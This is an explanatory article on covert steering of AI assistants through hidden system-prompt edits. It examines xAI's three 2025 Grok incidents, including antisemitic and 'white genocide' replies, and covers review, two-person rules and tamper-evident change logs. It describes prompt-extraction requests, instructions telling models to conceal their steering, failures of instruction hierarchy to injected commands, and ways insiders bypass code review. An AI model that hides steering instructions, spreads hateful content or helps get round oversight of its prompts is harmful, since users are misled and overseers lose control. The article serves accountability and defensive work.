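# Change control and published system prompts as safeguards against covert steering of AI assistants

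## What is a system prompt, and how can it steer an assistant without users knowing?

A system prompt is a set of instructions, written in ordinary language, that a company places ahead of the user's messages to set how its AI assistant behaves. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on large language models, programs that answer by continuing the text they receive, and the system prompt is the first part of that text. It typically gives the assistant a name and a tone, lists the tools it can use and rules out some kinds of request. Some system prompts also set out how to handle politics. The length of system prompts varies a good deal. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected officially released prompts in mid-2025. The nine from Anthropic, which develops Claude, averaged 11,714 characters, and the four from xAI, which develops Grok, averaged 3,212.

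Users normally can't see the system prompt. Whoever edits it can change what the assistant tells everyone who uses it, and users have no direct way to find out. The risk drew wide attention in 2025, when xAI blamed employees for two edits to Grok's instructions. After the second, in May, the company put Grok's prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub and promised to keep them up to date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's review of AI companies. Publishing the prompt is one safeguard against its misuse. The other is change control, the rules and tools that govern who may alter a live system, who must approve the change and what the company records about it.

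### Why the model puts these instructions first

A chat service sends the model a list of messages, each labeled by source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has five labels: system for messages that OpenAI adds, developer for those from the builder of an application, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's own replies, and tool for the output of programs such as a search engine. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's fixed "root" rules, most of them prohibitions, outrank system messages, which outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. So if a system prompt forbids copyrighted content and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. Tool output has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some.

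The ranking comes from training. A model receives all the messages as one run of text that includes the labels, so developers have to teach the model to act on them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared writing the ranking into the system message and telling the model to follow it with training the model on examples made to teach the ranking. The training made the model far better at resisting users and tools that tried to override the system message. Developers fix the labels during training, so models learn fewer than five ranks, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026).

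The learned habit of ranking instructions by their source can fail. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) deals with cases in which current reasoning models fail to follow this ranking, for instance by treating a command inside an email as if it came from someone with authority. A system prompt therefore strongly influences an assistant's answers but doesn't guarantee any particular one. It can still be used for steering, since someone who wants to tilt an assistant's answers does not need to tilt all of them.

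### One request, layer by layer

Suppose that a user with web search switched on asks an assistant whether immigration lowers wages.

The first influence on an assistant's answer is the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed months before the user asked the question. They hold the model's knowledge and habits, including any political lean. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, found a slant when they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same request for criticism of Islam and of Christianity. The model declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered a qualified critique of some doctrines and movements, but for Christianity it produced a long list of harms.

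The main system prompt comes next. The company's software puts it at the start of the conversation, and Claude's apps do this every time. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it provides up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Outside developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API do not get this prompt.

The main prompt is often a template with conditional blocks that software includes or leaves out for each request. xAI keeps Grok's prompts on GitHub in a template language called Jinja. In the Grok 3 template of May 2025, which the Chinese cloud company Volcengine reposted in *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a line about searching the web and X is included unless a setting has disabled search, and a passage about remembering earlier conversations is included only if memory is on. The assistant can therefore receive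 different instructions for two people who ask the same question at the same time.

A system or developer message also lists each tool, with documentation on what it does and how to call it. The wording of that documentation affects when the model looks something up and what it looks for. Saved memories and the user's custom settings may follow, and the question about wages comes after all of this.

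The model may now call the search tool. The company's software runs the search and appends the results to the conversation as a tool message, and the model runs again on the longer text. The software can also add instructions at this point, for example on which sources to trust. The system prompt itself can also change when search is on. Anthropic, for example, uses other versions of its system prompt for chats with web search on and does not publish them. Even without added instructions, the choice of sources affects the answer because the model draws its facts from them.

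Last, other software may check the answer before or after the user sees it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the product layers outside the model. A filter in one of these layers can block an answer even when the system prompt has no instruction to do so.

The deployed prompt is all the instruction text that the live service gives the model, including text that code adds at the time of the request. In the example, it includes the main prompt, the conditional blocks that applied, the tool descriptions and any instructions that came with the search results. It does not include the weights or the output filters. The published prompt is the text that a company releases and describes as its system prompt, and it may cover all of the deployed prompt or only part of it. When one company builds a product on another's model, both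 add instructions, and neither necessarily sees the other's.

### A quick edit and a slow one

The model processes the deployed prompt afresh for each request, so a changed sentence takes effect in the next conversation, with the same weights and the same computers. Neumann, Pi and Singh contrast this with retraining. They cite xAI, which changed the published prompt of its "Ask Grok" function on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025, adding and removing lines on political incorrectness, vulgarity and whose views Grok should reflect. One added line, which the software developer Simon Willison found in the public record of changes, instructed Grok to answer from its own analysis and "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

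Altering a model's weights takes more work than editing its system prompt. Phan and colleagues did it to reduce political slant in Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and needed only about a thousand training prompts. But they also had to catalogue manipulation techniques, set up a second AI model to score every answer, run the training, and test whether it had also made the model evasive. The process is longer still at a large company. OpenAI says that training may lag behind changes to its written rules, that it can teach unintended behaviour, and that the rules usually describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models. A prompt edit can also go wrong, but whoever made it can undo it in minutes.

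For these reasons, Kröger and Barkett (2025) single out the system prompt in *Don't Change My View* as the practical, low-effort way for a provider to push a model towards an ideology.

### How much one instruction can change

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, measured the effect of putting information about the user in the system prompt instead of the user's own message. They tested a larger and a smaller commercial model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, using 50 descriptions of demographic groups that covered race, politics, religion, union membership, health, and sex and sexual orientation.

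In the first experiment, the researchers told a model that it was talking to a member of one group, such as a socialist, and asked it for 200 words on each of the 50 groups. They repeated this for every kind of listener, and a separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, they subtracted the lowest negativity score across listeners from the highest, then averaged these gaps over all the groups. A model that described people the same way to every listener would score zero. The figures below are the average gap when the system prompt named the listener minus the average gap when the user's message did, so a positive number means that naming the listener in the system prompt made descriptions depend more on the audience.

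| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |

Five of the six models showed the effect, and it was stronger in the larger model of each pair. When the researchers only hinted at the listener's identity through tastes and habits, the differences were mostly smaller, and for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B the difference reversed direction.

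When the system prompt identified the listener as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality and worker exploitation". It told a nationalist identified the same way that centrists lack courage and conviction. When the identities appeared in the user's message instead, both listeners got nearly the same bland paragraph about people who draw ideas from left and right.

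In the second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 scenarios, such as the allocation of a donor organ, each with four cases for the models to rank by priority. They compared these rankings with those each model gave with no information about the user. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, naming the user's group in the system prompt moved the rankings further from that baseline than naming it in the user's message did. When the researchers hinted at the group instead of naming it, the larger models showed the opposite pattern. This result is weaker than that of the first experiment, and the error bars in both experiments show the spread between groups, not statistical significance.

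The study also cannot isolate the effect of placing text in the system prompt, because the system-prompt version both named the listener and told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", an instruction missing from the version in the user's message. This hardly matters here, since a company that edits its system prompt controls both the placement and the wording. The first experiment shows fairly clearly that two short sentences, invisible to the user, were enough to change how these models described other people. The models date from 2024, and the size of the effect in current ones may differ.

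Evidence suggests that system prompts can also steer a model's political answers, though there is some dispute over how far. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, a 2026 paper, cites a finding by Bućan and colleagues that when a system prompt assigns a persona, the persona determines the model's political answers and the choice of model does not. Kröger and Barkett, writing a year earlier, considered it an open question whether anyone can hold a model to one coherent ideology. But a consistent push on a single issue would be enough for covert steering.

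### Covert steering

Covert steering means shaping an assistant's answers on a contested matter without telling users. This excludes a hidden instruction to keep answers short, which involves nothing contested, and a chatbot that a political party openly labels as its own. It also excludes a slant that emerges from training without anyone intending it, which is a separate problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* counts selective emphasis, omitting viewpoints and refusing to engage with a controversial topic as forms of steering, along with outright manipulation. In one of its examples, an outside developer's hidden instruction makes the assistant argue against affirmative action. OpenAI generally allows developers to override the neutral default in this way, but notes that the user may not know that anyone has done so.

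Knowing that system prompts exist does little to protect users. In a survey of 109 people by Neumann, Pi and Singh, 43.1% knew about system prompts, 45% had suspected something like them existed and 11.9% had no idea. Most respondents used AI regularly, so the general public probably knows less. Even respondents who knew about system prompts could not have said what one contained on a given day, and asking the assistant is unreliable because many companies instruct it to keep the prompt confidential.

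Users can learn little about covert steering from the answers themselves. Phan and colleagues point out that saying a speech went down well but included controversial claims leaves the opposite impression from saying it included controversial claims but went down well, though the facts are the same. Each sentence is defensible. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many answers on matched topics, and an ordinary user has just one conversation. Models also word their answers differently from one run to the next, so a user who does notice a change cannot easily tell whether it came from an edit to the system prompt or from chance.

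A system prompt can also tell a model to hide the instructions it follows. Kröger and Barkett built test prompts that gave a model a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it to let its values guide its responses "without explicit mention". *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested whether a model would follow an instruction to conceal its role. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo agree or disagree with political statements while impersonating, for example, a Democrat or a Republican. When it was free to mention the role, it did so in 18% to 89% of its explanations, depending on the role. When they told it never to mention the role, three of the roles significantly shifted its answers, and its explanations never mentioned those roles. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model and newer ones may behave differently, but they are generally better at following instructions, which here would help the person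 who wrote the instruction.

### The employee and the owner

An instruction like that can come from an employee or from the company's owner. An employee who changes the prompt without the approval that company rules require makes an unauthorized edit, which is how xAI explained the 2025 cases. The owner is the person or body with final authority over the company, able to hire, dismiss and change its rules. If the owner wants a line in the prompt, staff can take it through every required step, making it an authorized edit, whatever it says. OpenAI has pledged never to use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, but this is a promise about authorized edits that OpenAI can rewrite.

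The two edits could be identical word for word, and the user would be equally unaware of both. They differ in who approved them, which outsiders usually learn only from the company. An owner could also quietly approve an edit and call it unauthorized once people complain, and no one could tell from the text of the prompt.

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a proposed change before it takes effect. This is mainly a check on the employee, since the reviewers work for the owner. Publishing the system prompt could expose covert steering by either the employee or the owner, provided that the published prompt matches the deployed one.

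## What happened to Grok's instructions in 2025, and what did xAI promise?

In February, May and July 2025, Grok gave answers on political subjects that xAI later blamed on changes to the chatbot's instructions. The company attributed the first change to an employee, the second to someone who bypassed its review process, and the third to an update that reactivated old code. Throughout this period, Elon Musk controlled both xAI and X, the social network where Grok publicly replies to users. Each time, users complained before xAI acknowledged a problem.

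### February: the line about Musk and Trump

xAI released its Grok 3 model in mid-February, and within days the model was embarrassing the company. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok listed Donald Trump first. It also named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI stopped the death-penalty answers by adding a line to the prompt that kept Grok from commenting on such cases. So the company was already using the prompt, openly enough, to switch off answers it did not want.

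On 23 February, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of another instruction: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Latin Times (2025) reproduced a post in which Walls described the instruction as part of the prompt "that returns search results". It therefore seems to have come with the search tool's text and may not have been in the main prompt.

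The line was easy to find. According to eWeek, a user told Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when looking for the biggest disinformation spreader on X, and Grok listed them. The line also appeared in Grok's "Think" mode, which shows users the reasoning the model writes before it answers. *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reports that TechCrunch got the same result once, but that Grok was mentioning Trump again by Sunday morning, 23 February.

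The instruction worked only in part. *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) quotes a Business Insider report in which Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for biggest spreader of disinformation, while its visible reasoning contained the order to ignore sources that said so. A model that ignores a search result can still draw on what it learned in training.

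Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the instruction on X and blamed an unnamed colleague. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) collected his posts. Babuschkin wrote that the employee, who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, but made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said that xAI had reverted the line as soon as users pointed it out and that "Elon was not involved at any point". If the negative posts were complaints about Grok 3, which had been out for less than a week, the line lasted a few days at most.

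Babuschkin said the episode showed that "the system is working as it should", because xAI kept its prompts open. At the time, they were open only in that Grok would show them to a user who asked. xAI did not start publishing them until May. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep the text from slipping into answers by accident.

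It is less clear whether anyone at xAI reviewed the change. eWeek reported that Babuschkin said code reviewers missed it, and The Decoder wrote that it had reportedly passed through review unnoticed before a larger update went live. Both outlets paraphrased the post without printing it. The posts that other outlets quoted word for word mention only that the employee didn't ask first. They prompted a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, to ask publicly whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*.

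Both versions can be true. The employee may have consulted nobody and put the line into a larger batch of changes, which a reviewer approved without noticing it. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. If it is right, xAI already reviewed prompt changes in February, and the review failed to catch the line.

### May: "white genocide"

According to xAI, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the bot that answers X users who tag @grok. Later that day, the bot was bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that white farmers there are victims of an organized killing campaign, in replies to people who had asked about something else.

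When a baseball podcast's account asked for shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok gave a figure and then moved on to farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer", as quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?" Grok replied that the claim of white genocide was highly controversial. Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a report that Newsday (2025) carried, that chatbot answers normally vary, but these made nearly identical points whatever the question. She guessed that someone had hard-coded the response and made it come up far more often than intended.

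Two other researchers suspected the system prompt before xAI gave an explanation. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that a subtler change to the model would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt, but said that additional training could have gone wrong or that xAI could have deliberately strengthened the concept inside the model. xAI later said the cause was a prompt edit, as both researchers had suspected, so this is the best-supported part of its account.

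Grok's replies brought up "white genocide" in South Africa more than they argued for any conclusion about it. They often called the claim "highly debated", and some cited South African courts and official data against it. This makes it difficult to say what the inserted text was. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that when users asked, Grok produced an instruction to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to work it into unrelated answers. Grok did work the subject into unrelated answers, but its replies are a poor match for an instruction to accept the narrative as real. Grok's version is also weak evidence because chatbots can invent such texts, and xAI's statement did not include the real one.

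xAI gave a start time for the edit but no end time. Reporters at the time spoke of a few hours of strange replies. Since 404 Media described them as lasting all afternoon, the edit was probably live for at least six hours, even if that means afternoon on the US East Coast. Someone then deleted many of the replies, which left outsiders to work from screenshots.

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, before it posted an explanation late on Thursday. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* printed the statement in full. An "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", which violated xAI's policies and values. On how this could happen there was one sentence: "Our existing code review process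 for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident."

xAI did not say who had made the change or how. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company also did not say what had happened to the people involved. Many news reports referred to a rogue employee, but xAI's statement did not use that phrase. The company promised to stop employees from making unreviewed changes, which implies that an employee made this one.

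Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* pointed to the wording and suggested that Musk might be responsible. A day before the edit, Musk had shared a video of a South African street lined with hundreds of white crosses. The person who posted it claimed that each cross represented a murdered white farmer, but Grok told users that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo conceded that it had no proof and that staff could have made the change to please Musk without being asked. Nothing made public since then identifies who made the February or May edits.

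That same week, on 15 May, Grok also said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". Accounts differ on whether xAI tied this to the edit. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that it did, while The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) found that the company had not clarified the matter, and xAI's statement doesn't mention the Holocaust. The prompt that xAI put on GitHub that Thursday told Grok to be extremely skeptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". An approved instruction like that could have produced the same answer without any unauthorized edit, though nobody outside xAI can test this.

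### July: sixteen hours of antisemitic posts

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the company added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it had good evidence for them. This was one of several published edits that followed Musk's complaints about Grok's politics.

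On Tuesday 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic material on X. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a troll account with the surname Steinberg had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok answered that people with such surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism" and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When asked which historical figure could best deal with this, it recommended Adolf Hitler, then described rounding people up into camps as effective. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler". Grok repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in one hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

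xAI explained itself on the night of 11 July in a thread from the Grok account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated code upstream of the bot, meaning code that does its work before the model receives the post it is to answer. The update brought in "deprecated instructions", ones that xAI no longer meant to use, on how Grok should interpret people's posts. It was live for 16 hours.

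To find out which instructions had done the damage, xAI ran what it called ablations and experiments. An ablation removes one part of a system and checks whether the behavior changes. Here that would mean deleting a line from the instructions, giving Grok the same posts again and comparing the replies. xAI concluded that three lines were responsible, lines that its public repository had not contained:

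- One told Grok to tell it like it is and that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect them in the response.
- The last began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and asked Grok not to repeat information already in the post.

According to xAI, the lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech. The instruction on tone was especially harmful because Grok gave more weight to matching earlier posts than to refusing a hateful request. None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or any political position. If xAI's tests were sound, ordinary-looking style advice was enough to make Grok produce Nazi propaganda when it replied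 to extremists.

The timing holds up fairly well. Sixteen hours after 11 PM Pacific is 3 PM Pacific, or 6 PM Eastern, which is about when Czopek says Grok first disavowed the posts. The cause is harder to check. xAI withdrew the published line about political incorrectness on the same Tuesday, so that line and the revived ones were in effect at the same time and were removed within hours of each other. Only xAI's own tests could separate their effects, and the company announced its conclusions from those tests without the results.

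Musk gave other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits the thread. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post from three days later, in which Musk described spending several hours on the problem with the system prompt and finding "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI said at about the same time that the faulty code was independent of the underlying language model. Both accounts could be true if the old lines set off something already in the weights, and Musk may have been writing about Grok's politics in general. But with Musk blaming the model and xAI clearing it, outsiders have no settled account of the cause.

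### Comparing the explanations

| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Ignore sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | "A specific response on a political topic"; xAI gave no text | Three old lines on bluntness, tone and engaging replies |
| Location | Text that came with search results | Prompt of the bot on X | Code upstream of the bot on X |
| Time live | A few days at most | Several hours | 16 hours |
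| How users noticed | Grok revealed the line | Off-topic replies | Antisemitic posts |
| xAI's explanation | A lone employee didn't ask first | Someone bypassed code review | An update revived deprecated code |
| Person blamed | Unnamed former OpenAI employee | Nobody identified | Nobody |

xAI did not describe the July change as unauthorized. The update presumably went through the company's normal process, which would make it an authorized edit with contents that nobody intended.

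Outsiders could confirm what Grok did in all three cases. Users posted its replies, and journalists reproduced the behavior in February and May. In February they also had the text of the instruction. Only xAI has explained how the instructions got there, including the February employee's motive and former employer, the assurance that Musk was not involved, the 3:15 AM edit and bypassed review in May, and the deprecated code in July. These claims may well be true, since Babuschkin and the company were in a position to know and admitted failures they could have left vague. But they also had an obvious interest in distancing the company's owner from the changes, and they released no internal record, such as a change log, that would let anyone else check.

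No published outside inquiry seems to have examined the edits. On 21 July, 16 members of Congress wrote to Musk, asking among other things which checks xAI had put in place after May. Later investigations of the company had a different focus. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters in April 2026 that SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, had warned investors in a prospectus about multiple investigations into sexually abusive imagery made with xAI's tools.

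### The pledges

xAI made three promises in its May statement:

- **Published prompts.** "Starting now, we are publishing our Grok system prompts openly on GitHub." Anyone could then read them and comment on each change.
- **Review.** The company would add checks and measures so that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review".
- **Monitoring.** It was setting up "a 24/7 monitoring team" for incidents that automated systems did not catch, "so we can respond faster if all other measures fail".

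xAI did not promise that the published text would include everything the live service gives the model, or that it would appear before a change took effect. It also did not describe the checks or say who would do the reviewing. The second promise covers employees but does not mention the owner. All three promises are about prompts and answers, so they do not cover other ways of changing what Grok says. The Decoder had found in April that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as top spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. When someone asked for openness about those other controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

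In July xAI said it had removed the deprecated code and "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse", and it published the bot's new system prompt on GitHub. On the evening of the posts, the Grok account had announced action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests a filter between the model and the public. Czopek's outlet, PolitiFact, asked xAI what steps it was taking on hate speech and got no answer. Unlike in May, the company made no new promise about who may change the instructions.

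xAI acted on the first promise at once. The Associated Press was quoting lines from GitHub on the day of the announcement, and reporters could follow the July edits there.

The July incident was the first real test of xAI's promise to monitor Grok around the clock, and xAI did poorly. The update went live at 11 PM, and xAI says it noticed the "undesired responses" the next morning. By its own account, it did not switch the bot off until about 3 PM, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the company knew. There may have been little to catch overnight, since the posts that journalists collected date from 8 July. Still, a team on duty around the clock should have been able to stop a bot that was publicly praising Hitler faster than that. In its apology, as reported, xAI did not explain what the team did that day or whether it existed yet.

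The review promise is the hardest to check because nothing about it is visible from outside xAI. The company does not appear to have said since what the extra checks were or when they took effect. The congressional letter included the question "What checks and measures did xAI enact?" and set a deadline of 11 August 2025 for written answers.

The closest thing to an inside account is a lawsuit that Devin Kim filed in California in June 2026. Kim, an engineer, joined xAI in 2024 and later led research tooling for Grok. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his allegation that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to its leadership. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the complaint is aimed at xAI cofounder Jimmy Ba, who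 allegedly ignored Musk's direction to put safety processes in place. No court had tested these claims when Kim sued, and the reported claims do not deal with prompt review. If Kim is right, some of xAI's safety processes were still missing or disputed months after the company had promised stricter controls.

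## How do code review, two-person rules and change logs work, and would they have stopped these edits?

xAI has not described its review process, but software companies have long had to control changes to their code, and the usual safeguards are public. Two standards set them out in detail. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalog from the US government's standards institute, written mainly for federal agencies. SLSA's *Source* belongs to an open standard for protecting software from tampering. Both can apply to a system prompt, since it is text that a live service loads, much like a settings file.

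### One edit, from draft to users

Suppose an engineer adds one sentence to an assistant's system prompt, telling it to send people who ask how to vote to official election websites.

A careful company keeps the prompt in a repository, which stores every version of a set of files. The engineer adds the sentence to a separate copy, called a branch, and proposes merging it into the main branch, where the live service gets its text. The repository software shows the old and new text together, with the added sentence highlighted.

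The company has protected the main branch, which means the software rejects any change that fails to meet set conditions. Here the condition is code review, in which a second engineer must approve the sentence. Under SLSA's rules, the reviewer must look again if the author alters the sentence after the review. Otherwise someone could get a harmless line approved and then replace it.

Next, a program asks the model the same set of questions under the old and new prompts and compares the answers. Some questions would be about voting, but most should be about other things, because a new instruction can affect unrelated answers, as one did with Grok in May. The program has to ask each question several times because answers vary from run to run. NIST recommends running such checks in a separate test environment and looking for "intentional malice" as well as flaws.

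If the results look fine, the company might release the new prompt to 1% of conversations and compare them with the other 99% before releasing it more widely. After the full release, staff keep monitoring the answers with the help of automatic alarms, and restore the previous version from the repository if something goes wrong.

### Ways around the process

Someone with the right access can skip most of these steps, sometimes for a good reason.

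Whoever can set the conditions on the main branch can usually lift them. SLSA defines an administrator as a person who can perform privileged operations, which include changing security policies and the history of past changes. An administrator could briefly switch off the protection, merge an unreviewed line and switch the protection back on. The tests and the staged release would still apply, unless the same person controls those too.

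Companies also need a fast route for emergency changes, because a service can break when the usual reviewers are asleep. NIST accepts that an organization may set up emergency accounts without the normal approvals, and calls for software to disable them after a fixed period. Until the account is disabled, its holder can also use it for non-emergency edits. Emergency routes also tend to skip tests and staged releases, because these take time.

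Some services read their prompt from a settings page or database on the live system, so staff can change it without a new software release. Anyone who edits it there skips the draft, the review, the tests and the staged release, and the repository still shows the old version. NIST's remedies are to limit who can change a live system and to have software respond to unauthorized changes by alerting staff or halting the affected function.

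The deployed prompt can also change without anyone editing the prompt file, because other code adds text to it when a request comes in. A company that protects only the file has no check on that code. Bots create a similar gap, because SLSA lets an organization permanently exempt a trusted bot from review, such as one that moves code between repositories.

### A policy and a two-person rule

A written review policy works only if employees follow it. According to Igor Babuschkin, the employee who changed Grok's instructions in February did so without asking anyone. If a company has only a policy, such an edit still goes live, and the company finds out later from its records or its users. Under a two-person rule, the software blocks the edit until a second person approves it.

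SLSA has four levels of increasingly strict change control. Level 1 requires the organization to keep its files under version control. Level 2 adds a reliable history of who changed what and when, which lets the company identify the author of a bad edit but not prevent the edit. Level 3 requires software to continuously enforce whatever controls the organization has chosen, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch. If an administrator turns a control off, the organization can claim that control only from a new starting point, and anyone who checks the record can see the break.

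NIST's version, dual authorization, goes further by requiring two qualified people both to approve a change and to carry it out. SLSA's rule covers the repository, so a company could follow it and still let one person change the live settings. But NIST lets each organization choose which parts of its system need two people, so a company could comply by listing the prompt file and leaving out the live settings.

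Two people can also collude, and NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make this harder. A more ordinary weakness is a reviewer who approves a long batch of changes without reading each line, or one who would risk too much by refusing, which is most likely when the request comes from the owner.

xAI promised in May that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". That reads like a two-person rule, but a company could use the same words for a policy with a stern reminder attached, and xAI has not said which it meant.

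### What makes a change log trustworthy

A change log records who changed what, when, and with whose approval. It doesn't prevent edits, but it lets a company find the person responsible, as long as that person couldn't alter the log. NIST warns that people with privileged access may alter the records when they are being audited.

The usual protection is to chain the entries together with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. If one letter of the text changes, the fingerprint changes completely, and with a modern hash function nobody can feasibly find a second text that has the same fingerprint. In a chained log, the fingerprint of each entry comes from its own text plus the fingerprint of the entry before it:

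fingerprint of entry 40 = hash(text of entry 40 + fingerprint of entry 39)

Suppose a log has 60 entries and an employee removes the 40th. The fingerprint of every later entry changes, so the employee has to recompute the rest of the chain, and its last fingerprint will differ from the original. Anyone who wrote down the original last fingerprint can tell that somebody rewrote the log. Git, the most widely used repository software, links its versions in this way. According to SLSA, removing one version changes the identifier of every version built on it.

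The chain reveals tampering only to someone who has an earlier fingerprint. If the company holds the only copy, it can rebuild the whole chain and nobody will know. NIST therefore lists further measures: storing the log on a physically separate system, writing it to discs that can't be overwritten, signing it with a secret key, and requiring two people to delete anything. Digital signatures also tie an approval to a particular reviewer, who can't later deny giving it.

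A log also doesn't capture edits that bypass it. xAI said in May that it would publish a changelog along with the prompts, according to TechCrunch's *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. Because the prompts are on GitHub, an outsider who keeps a copy of the Git history can detect whether it has been rewritten. That protects the record of the published prompt, but it doesn't show what xAI changed on its servers. The company must have had some internal record too, since it could date the May edit to about 3:15 a.m.

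### The three Grok edits

The table shows how each control would have affected the three incidents. "Blocked" means the edit would not have gone live, "caught" means xAI would have noticed it, and "missed" means it would have gone live unnoticed. These judgments rest on xAI's own accounts.

| Control | February: Musk and Trump | May: "white genocide" | July: antisemitic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy asking for review | Missed | Missed | Missed |
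| Two-person rule on prompt files | Blocked if the employee acted alone; missed if a reviewer overlooked the line | Blocked, unless the person used administrator rights or edited the live system | Missed, since the revived text came from other code |
| Two-person rule on live settings | Missed, if the edit went through the repository | Blocked, if the person edited the live system | Missed |
| Behavior tests before release | Caught if the tests asked who spreads misinformation | Caught, if the edit went through them | Caught if the tests used the full deployed prompt and extremist threads |
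| Automatic comparison of live and approved text | Missed if a reviewer had approved the line | Caught, if the person edited the live system | Caught if it covered text added by code |
| Staged release | Probably missed | Caught | Probably caught |
| Monitoring of answers | Probably missed, since few answers changed | Caught | Caught, but xAI was slow to act |
| Change log | Identifies the author and any reviewer | Identifies the author, if the edit passed through it | Identifies the code update |

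The May edit is the strongest case for a two-person rule. If the rule had covered every route to the live prompt, whoever made the edit at 3:15 a.m. would have needed an accomplice or a careless colleague to approve it at that hour. xAI said that someone "circumvented" its code review, which suggests that the rule did not exist or did not cover every route.

Testing would have been less useful in May than it seems, because someone who gets around the reviewers has probably got around the tests as well. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told 404 Media that if a system prompt was to blame, xAI had released it without sufficient testing. A single question about baseball would have exposed the problem, but only if the edit had gone through testing.

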